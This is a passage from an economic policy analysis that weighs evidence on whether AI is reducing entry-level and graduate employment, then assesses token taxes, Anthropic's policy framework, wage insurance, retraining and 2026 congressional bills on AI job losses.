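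McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged". Claude does not handle all the tasks in any single occupation on the Labor Department's list, and people with more expertise get better results from it. He wrote that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher in a year's time. In a July 2026 article for Fortune, Lichtenberg treats this as evidence against the size and timing of Amodei's original warning. That seems right for the forecast of 10–20% unemployment, although the forecast period has not ended. It is much weaker evidence against the forecast about entry-level jobs, because a comparison of unemployment by occupation leaves out people who have never had a job.

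McCrory's measure also relies on one company's product, and people may use other AI models for different work. His conclusion is more credible because it contradicts his own chief executive, but a reassuring finding is also convenient for a company that sells AI.

The best evidence on the most recent graduates comes from a University of California, Los Angeles, study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026). It uses the household survey to follow people aged 22–25 who have a bachelor's degree and are no longer studying. It concentrates on June, July and August, when new graduates look for work and their unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Summer 2026 may also be the first in which enough firms used AI for an effect to be visible.

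Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among recent graduates followed its usual seasonal pattern and did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. One of the main objections to relying on official unemployment is that it leaves out people who want a job but aren't actively looking, so Fairlie and Wu also calculated a rate that included this group, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". This rate was nearly two points higher but also showed no significant increase in 2026.

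Fairlie and Wu could have missed a modest effect, because recent graduates are a small part of the survey they used, which covers about 60,000 households. Their baseline is 2022 to 2025, so if AI was already hurting graduates then, it would include some of the damage. They also measure whether graduates have a job, not whether they have the entry-level white-collar jobs Amodei was warning about. They present their findings as descriptive and don't claim to have settled what AI has caused.

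Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations and found that real wage growth was 6.7% lower in those exposed to AI, but they found no detectable job losses. Employers may find it easier to hold down pay than to reorganise work with fewer people. But workers in general are losing purchasing power, since average hourly earnings across the economy grew by only 3.0% in the year to November, with inflation near 4%. Only the difference between occupations can therefore count as evidence about AI, and a single paper from an investment firm is weak support for that difference.

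### How fewer young workers can mean no more unemployment

A large effect on young workers is compatible with no effect on unemployment, as a simple example shows. Suppose firms employ 1,000 workers spread evenly across the ages 22 to 25, recruit only at 22, and nobody leaves. Each year 250 workers turn 26, so hiring 250 people a year keeps the group at 1,000. If firms cut hiring to 190 a year, the group shrinks to 820 after three years, an 18% fall, without any layoffs. The workers who turn 26 keep their jobs, so employment of experienced workers doesn't fall.

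The effect on the national unemployment rate would be small. If 3 million people aged 22–25 would be working in AI-exposed occupations without the gap, a 19% shortfall would be 570,000 people. If all of them were looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about a third of a percentage point higher. If most of them took other jobs or went back to university, the effect would be undetectable in a rate that has moved by half a point in a year for other reasons.

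The official figures fit a labour market with little hiring and few layoffs. In October, 1.73 million people had permanently lost a job, slightly fewer than in June. About 44% of unemployed people were entering the labour force for the first time or returning to it.

Freelancers have less protection than employees because clients can stop ordering work at any time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Other research found that demand dropped sharply for freelance writing and translation but rose 24% for machine-learning programming.

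### Other possible causes

AI is not the only possible cause of low hiring among young people. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes it to a low hiring rate across the whole economy, which hurts graduates because they need to be hired. Hiring is low in all industries, not just those that employ many graduates. The information sector has lost jobs, but only 2.3% of young graduates work there. In a separate analysis, the institute found job growth in the occupations that young graduates tend to fill.

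A hiring freeze convincingly explains why young people in general are struggling, but it doesn't explain the payroll result, which compares young people in exposed occupations with those in less exposed ones. A freeze that affected all of them equally would not create a gap between the two groups, so another cause must have affected the exposed occupations more.

High interest rates are one possible explanation, because technology firms and start-ups rely on cheap finance. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the latest weak hiring to interest rates and inflation. Technology firms also hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 and have had to correct for it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the payroll pattern remains when researchers control for interest rates and when they exclude the technology industry. That exclusion addresses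 much of the over-hiring explanation, but not over-hiring at banks or consultancies. A correction should fade, though, and the gap was still widening in mid-2026.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) disputes the usual view that the decline began with the chatbot's release in November 2022. If it began earlier, AI can't have started it, but AI could still have deepened a decline started by interest rates or over-hiring. The 19% figure would then reflect a mixture of causes.

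Remote work, rather than AI, may explain much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. Unemployment among graduates under 29 averaged 3.1% in the three years before the pandemic and 3.7% between 2022 and 2025. Economists at the New York Fed attribute 64% of this rise to remote work, according to The Daily Upside. Managers find it harder to train beginners remotely, so they prefer people who already know the job. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in summer 2026 was related to how easily people in an occupation could work remotely.

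The payroll pattern also holds when remote work is controlled for. But most jobs that people can do from home are done on a computer, and those are also the jobs most exposed to AI, so a statistical control can't cleanly separate the two factors. The New York Fed's explanation covers a rise of 0.6 points up to 2025. It doesn't cover any effect AI agents have had since then.

A tax change could have hurt programmers in particular. From 2022, US companies had to deduct the cost of software development over five years instead of all at once. Congress reversed this for domestic work in July 2025, but the gap for young workers kept widening, so the tax rule is unlikely to be the main cause. Tariff uncertainty is harder to rule out because it can make any employer postpone hiring, but it should affect firms that depend on imported goods more than those that sell legal advice or software.

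A larger supply of graduates could raise their unemployment rate even if firms hired as many as before. But it would not normally reduce the number of young people working in exposed occupations, which the payroll study measures, because more applicants should push pay down and, if anything, employment up. Fairlie and Wu's comparison with older graduates helps rule out a general fall in demand for people with degrees, but not the effect of a larger supply, because additional new graduates compete mainly with each other.

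The Burning Glass Institute's comparison with a trend rules out the fewest of these causes. McCrory's analysis and Edlich and Slok's both compare occupations over the same period, which rules out shocks that affected every occupation equally. None of the three can rule out a shock that affected office work in particular.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Company announcements are less reliable evidence than any of these studies, though they seem more direct. An executive who has hired too many people or lost customers has good reason to blame AI for layoffs, because investors may then see the cuts as a sign of efficiency. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, calls AI a convenient scapegoat. He argues that until December 2025 it was "not actually good enough to do any of the jobs" that firms were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he has his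 own reasons to play down the harm. But if he is right about the date, AI can't explain most of the payroll gap, which was already there in August 2025.

A firm may also cut staff to pay for AI equipment, or because it expects AI to do their work later. Neither reason shows that AI can do the work. Layoff announcements usually leave out new jobs, so adding up the announced cuts doesn't give the net change in employment. The announcements can also understate displacement, because some firms may not mention AI for fear of a public backlash, and others may stop recruiting graduates without laying anyone off.

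## The token tax and other proposed responses

In the Axios interview where he gave his warning, Amodei suggested that perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies make each time someone uses a model could go to the government, which would redistribute it "in some way". The idea is known as a token tax, after the units of text in which AI companies measure use, although he described a tax on revenue. He admitted that the proposal was not in his economic interest.

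### What a 3% tax would raise

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei imagined an AI industry earning $3 trillion a year. A 3% tax on all of that would raise $90 billion. If unemployment rose to 10%, about 10 million more people would be out of work, and the tax would provide $9,000 a year for each of them. At 20% unemployment, it would provide about $3,300 each.

| Industry revenue per year | Yield of a 3% tax | Per worker, 10 million displaced | Per worker, 27 million displaced |
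|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $3 billion | $300 | $110 |
| $300 billion | $9 billion | $900 | $330 |
| $3 trillion | $90 billion | $9,000 | $3,300 |
| $33 trillion | $1 trillion | $100,000 | $37,000 |

AI companies' revenue today is a small fraction of $3 trillion, so the tax would raise little now. Axios wrote that it could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as Amodei expects, but did not say over how many years. To raise $1 trillion in one year, the industry would need revenue about as large as the US economy. At $90 billion a year, reaching $1 trillion would take 11 years.

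A token tax might not replace the revenue the government loses when people stop earning. If 10 million displaced workers had each paid $10,000 a year in federal income and payroll taxes, the government would lose $100 billion a year. The tax could help pay for retraining or longer unemployment benefits, but it couldn't support a large part of the population.

### Who would pay, and how they could avoid it

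Governments could tax AI at several points, and the choice matters more than the label.

| Tax on | Who probably bears it | Main way to avoid it | Effect on AI that helps workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Mostly AI users, through higher prices | Run a free model in-house or use a foreign one | Discourages it |
| Computing power | Data-centre owners, then AI users | Build or rent data centres abroad | Discourages it |
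| Revenue | AI companies and their customers | Bundle AI with other products | Discourages it |
| Profits | Mostly shareholders | Shift profits abroad | Little, if the tax spares ordinary returns |
| Capital gains | Investors | Keep the shares until death | Little directly, but it may reduce investment |

The first three taxes do not distinguish between an AI tool that replaces a paralegal and one that helps a nurse. PYMNTS reports this objection from the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who points out that a tax on computing power would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. He also warns that heavy taxation could push AI development overseas.

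A token tax is fairly easy to collect from large AI companies, because they already count tokens to bill customers. But a fixed charge per token would fall hardest on cheap models. A charge of $1 per million tokens would double the price of a model that costs $1 per million, but add only 4% to the price of one that costs $25. A tax set as a percentage of revenue would avoid that problem. Neither tax would reach a firm that runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. The AI Daily Brief also cites technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey's complaint that a token tax would make foreign models more attractive.

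Taxes on profits and capital gains don't require anyone to define AI, but AI companies may reinvest everything they earn and report little profit for years. Investors pay capital gains tax only when they sell, and under current law their heirs owe no tax on gains made before the investor's death. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) puts the effective tax rate on the gains of the richest fifth of households at only about 9%.

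In their most disruptive scenario, AI raises productivity growth by one percentage point a year for 30 years, and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Federal debt ends up lower than in official projections by 49% of GDP. If the same households received part of that income as wages, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP, because the government taxes wages more heavily than capital income. This is a strong argument for fixing capital taxation before creating an AI tax. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* reaches the same conclusion. But higher taxes on capital would reduce saving and investment, and capital can move abroad.

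### The case against taxing business inputs

Economists usually advise governments to tax what people consume rather than what firms buy to produce it. Suppose a clinic can process its claims with $100 of AI or $102 of staff time. A 3% tax on AI raises its cost to $103, so the clinic uses staff. The work now takes $2 more in resources, and the tax raises no revenue.

Taxes on inputs also add up with each sale. If a software firm buys $100 of model use and sells the resulting AI tool to an accountant for $200, a 3% tax on both sales comes to $9. A company that built the model and the tool itself would pay only $6. The tax would therefore favour the largest AI companies.

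Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, accept token taxes on final consumers and oppose them on business use while people remain the main consumers of what the economy produces. They expect AI to reduce the share of income that goes to wages, and they want consumption taxes to make up the lost revenue. A consumption tax reaches owners of capital as well as workers, because both spend money. In their model, a constant consumption tax of rate *t* has the same effect as this pair of taxes:

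tax rate on wages = one-off tax rate on existing wealth = t ÷ (1 + t)

A 25% consumption tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth. *The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter article by the same economists, states that Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and that the company had no input into the analysis.

Exempting businesses makes sense for raising revenue, but it would leave untaxed the use of AI that worries Amodei. A law firm that replaced its junior associates with AI would pay nothing extra, while a student using a chatbot at home would pay the tax.

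The case for sparing businesses weakens when, for example, governments can't easily compensate people who lose their jobs. Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz showing that a tax on labour-replacing technology can then be worthwhile, because it encourages firms to develop tools that make workers more productive. In the clinic example, the extra $2 would be the price of keeping someone in work. But the tax stops working once AI has made most labour nearly worthless, because no tool can then raise labour's value enough.

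Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that the US tax code already favours investing in capital over employing people. A tax on AI could offset some of that bias, and so could a cut in payroll taxes, which add roughly 15% to the cost of employing someone. Cutting payroll taxes would not penalise useful AI, but it would weaken the link between what people pay into Social Security and what they receive.

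Korinek and Lockwood's last exception is much more speculative. If AI systems ran businesses themselves and reinvested nearly everything they produced, taxes on human consumption would miss most of the economy, and the government would need to tax AI's capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4%.

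### Amodei's June essay and Anthropic's framework

By June 2026 Amodei had moved from a single tax to a broader program. His essay that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for better data on AI's effects, incentives for firms to keep people employed and, if AI permanently reduces demand for labour, long-term income support. He suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reported this as a call for governments to tax AI companies, but the essay proposes such a tax only if job losses are large and permanent.

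A basic income would cost far more than a token tax could raise. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying everyone $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost over $5 trillion. A 3% tax could cover that only if AI companies earned about $170 trillion a year, more than the world economy produces.

Anthropic (2026) published its Economic Policy Framework alongside the essay. It matches policies to three levels of unemployment:

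| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts, wage insurance, tax credits for retaining staff, training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, aid to the worst-hit industries, payments for basic needs, measures to manage the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, with new taxes, basic income and public stakes in AI companies as possibilities |

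The capital accounts would give every American some investments, possibly including shares in AI companies. Anthropic concedes that they would not cushion job losses in the near term. At a 7% annual return, $1,000 invested today would be worth about $1,310 in four years, around the time Amodei's forecast period ends. AI companies would also gain new shareholders with an interest in their success.

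Anthropic includes levies on AI use, measured by tokens, computing power or revenue, only at the highest level, in a list of "candidate mechanisms" that it says it is not yet ready to advocate. This is more cautious than Amodei's position a year earlier, when he called the token tax a "reasonable solution". Anthropic does say it is willing to pay its "fair share", and its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals, commits $200 million to economic policy research and $150 million to a fellowship program for people early in their careers. That money may produce useful evidence, but it is far less than the cost of supporting millions of displaced workers.

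Anthropic uses the unemployment rate as its main trigger, which could miss a fall in graduate hiring. It also recommends watching wages, underemployment and labour force participation, but gives no thresholds for them.

### Should job losses slow AI down?

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios, "You can't just step in front of the train and stop it". He thought society could only steer it. In the June 2026 essay he wanted policy to buy time "by slowing down job loss". He said that people should readily accept the resulting costs and inefficiencies, and that AI's productivity gains would probably offset them.

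In its framework, Anthropic says it would support regulations and incentives to manage how quickly firms displace workers if unemployment reached around 10%, the bottom of Amodei's forecast range. It insists that these apply to every firm, because one that slowed down alone would lose business to competitors. But it doesn't say what a rule would require, such as a limit on layoffs or a minimum number of junior posts.

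Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block dangerous AI models, but only over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. Job losses are not among them, so under his proposals a company could release a model capable of replacing most junior analysts, and any restriction to slow displacement would fall on how employers used it.

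### Evidence on wage insurance and retraining

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take one that pays less. A US program for workers aged 50 and over who lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference for up to two years. Someone who went from $60,000 to $40,000 would have received $10,000 a year, subject to a cap. Congress let the program lapse, and it is closed to people who lost their jobs after June 2022.

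Anthropic cites a study finding that that program raised employment enough to pay for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts. Anthropic also acknowledges less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. Dynan and colleagues add that the American program had no notable effect on long-run earnings. The US evidence is promising for mid-career workers, but it comes from older people hurt by trade. Wage insurance would not help graduates who have no previous wage to insure.

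The record of retraining is also mixed. Anthropic reports weak or uneven results from traditional government programs, but significant income gains from shorter courses tied to particular employers and industries. Dynan and colleagues cite a study in which training and other support raised the earnings of workers displaced by trade, though the benefit faded over ten years as technology kept changing the jobs available. If AI changes office work faster than trade changed manufacturing, the benefit could fade sooner. Retraining also depends on finding occupations that are still hiring.

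Longer unemployment benefits are easier to introduce because the system already exists and nobody has to prove why they lost their job. Anthropic cites evidence that extended benefits did little to discourage job searches during the Great Recession and the pandemic. Dynan and colleagues cite a study showing that people search harder as their benefits run out. Both findings can be true, because searching harder makes little difference when there are few jobs. Unemployment insurance generally excludes people who have never worked. Anthropic's proposed payments for basic needs would therefore also cover new entrants who have searched for some time without finding work.

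### Protecting work instead of replacing income

Some politicians think the government should keep people employed rather than pay them while they are unemployed. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, argues in The American Prospect for an AI tax that would slow job losses and fund a public jobs program modelled on those of the 1930s.

Public opinion partly supports this view. Dynan and colleagues report a survey of 12,000 Americans in which 67% thought a future without traditional jobs would be mostly bad. When asked how people should get an income in such a future, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs and 31% chose a universal payment. In an experiment in a refugee camp, work improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone did, and two-thirds of those employed were willing to keep working temporarily without pay. But a German study found that long-term unemployed people became much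 more satisfied with life when they reached retirement. Some of the harm of unemployment may therefore come from a social expectation to work, which could change.

Public jobs are also expensive. The two largest programs of the 1930s each employed about 3 million people, in a labour force of about 50 million. A program of the same relative size would employ about 10 million today and, at $40,000 a job, cost $400 billion a year, more than four times the yield of a 3% tax on $3 trillion. Dynan and colleagues doubt that construction could absorb so many people, because it now depends on skilled workers and heavy equipment. They think care for children and older people is more suitable, but not every displaced financial analyst would want to do it or be good at it.

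Anthropic also wants to preserve work, and it proposes more public spending on jobs in care and education. It differs from Casar mainly in expecting to phase out some policies that tie income to employment if AI leaves too few jobs for everyone. It warns that such policies could then make matters worse. Protecting jobs is the better approach if the disruption is temporary, because people keep their skills and firms keep training beginners, but the cost will keep rising if the disruption is permanent.

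### What Congress has proposed

Members of Congress have introduced many bills on AI job losses, but none of the main ones has become law.

| Bill (2026) | Lead sponsor | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Rep. Casar | Taxes large AI companies to fund public jobs |
| National Workforce Transition Fund Act | Sen. Warner | Uses money tied to AI infrastructure for training and transition support |
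| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Sen. Kelly | Makes AI companies fund training and a stronger safety net |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Sen. Sanders | Takes half the equity of leading AI companies for a public fund |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Sen. Wyden | Extends and widens unemployment insurance |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Sens. Banks, Hassan, Hickenlooper and Husted | Tracks AI-related layoffs and studies rapid retraining |

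Rep. Greg Casar's bill is the closest to Amodei's original idea. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more, while unemployment is 5% or less. The rates would rise with unemployment. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Casar, 2026), a company using an open-weight model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. That closes a loophole, but tax officials would have to work out why a firm employs fewer people, which economists with millions of payroll records have struggled to do.

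Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* avoids this problem. Workers would not have to show that AI was the main cause of their difficulties, and the government would set priorities using evidence such as hiring trends and benefit claims. The bill is also one of the few proposals designed to help the people in Amodei's forecast, because it prioritizes recent graduates and "entry-level workers facing declining hiring conditions".

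Warner and Senator Ron Wyden also want to stop companies from deducting the full cost of data-centre equipment in the year they buy it. The Tax Foundation objects that this could drive data centres overseas and would prefer to tax the resulting profits, Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Adam Michel of the libertarian Cato Institute opposes AI taxes more generally, arguing in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* (2026) that they would hurt the workers they are supposed to help.

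Wyden's unemployment bill would allow benefits to last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Losing half of an assumed 15 million entry-level jobs would barely push unemployment that high, even if everyone affected was still looking for work. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, where unemployment reaches 4.6%, the longer benefits would never start and Casar's tax would stay at its lowest rate. Both bills would have strong effects at the unemployment Amodei predicted, but a collapse in entry-level hiring might not raise unemployment enough to trigger the longer benefits or a higher tax rate.

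Republicans have shown some interest too. Two of the four sponsors of the PREPARE Act are Republicans, and Fortune (2026) quoted President Trump in June as saying that AI companies would be "giving back something to the public". Agreeing to collect better data looks easier than agreeing on a tax. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.
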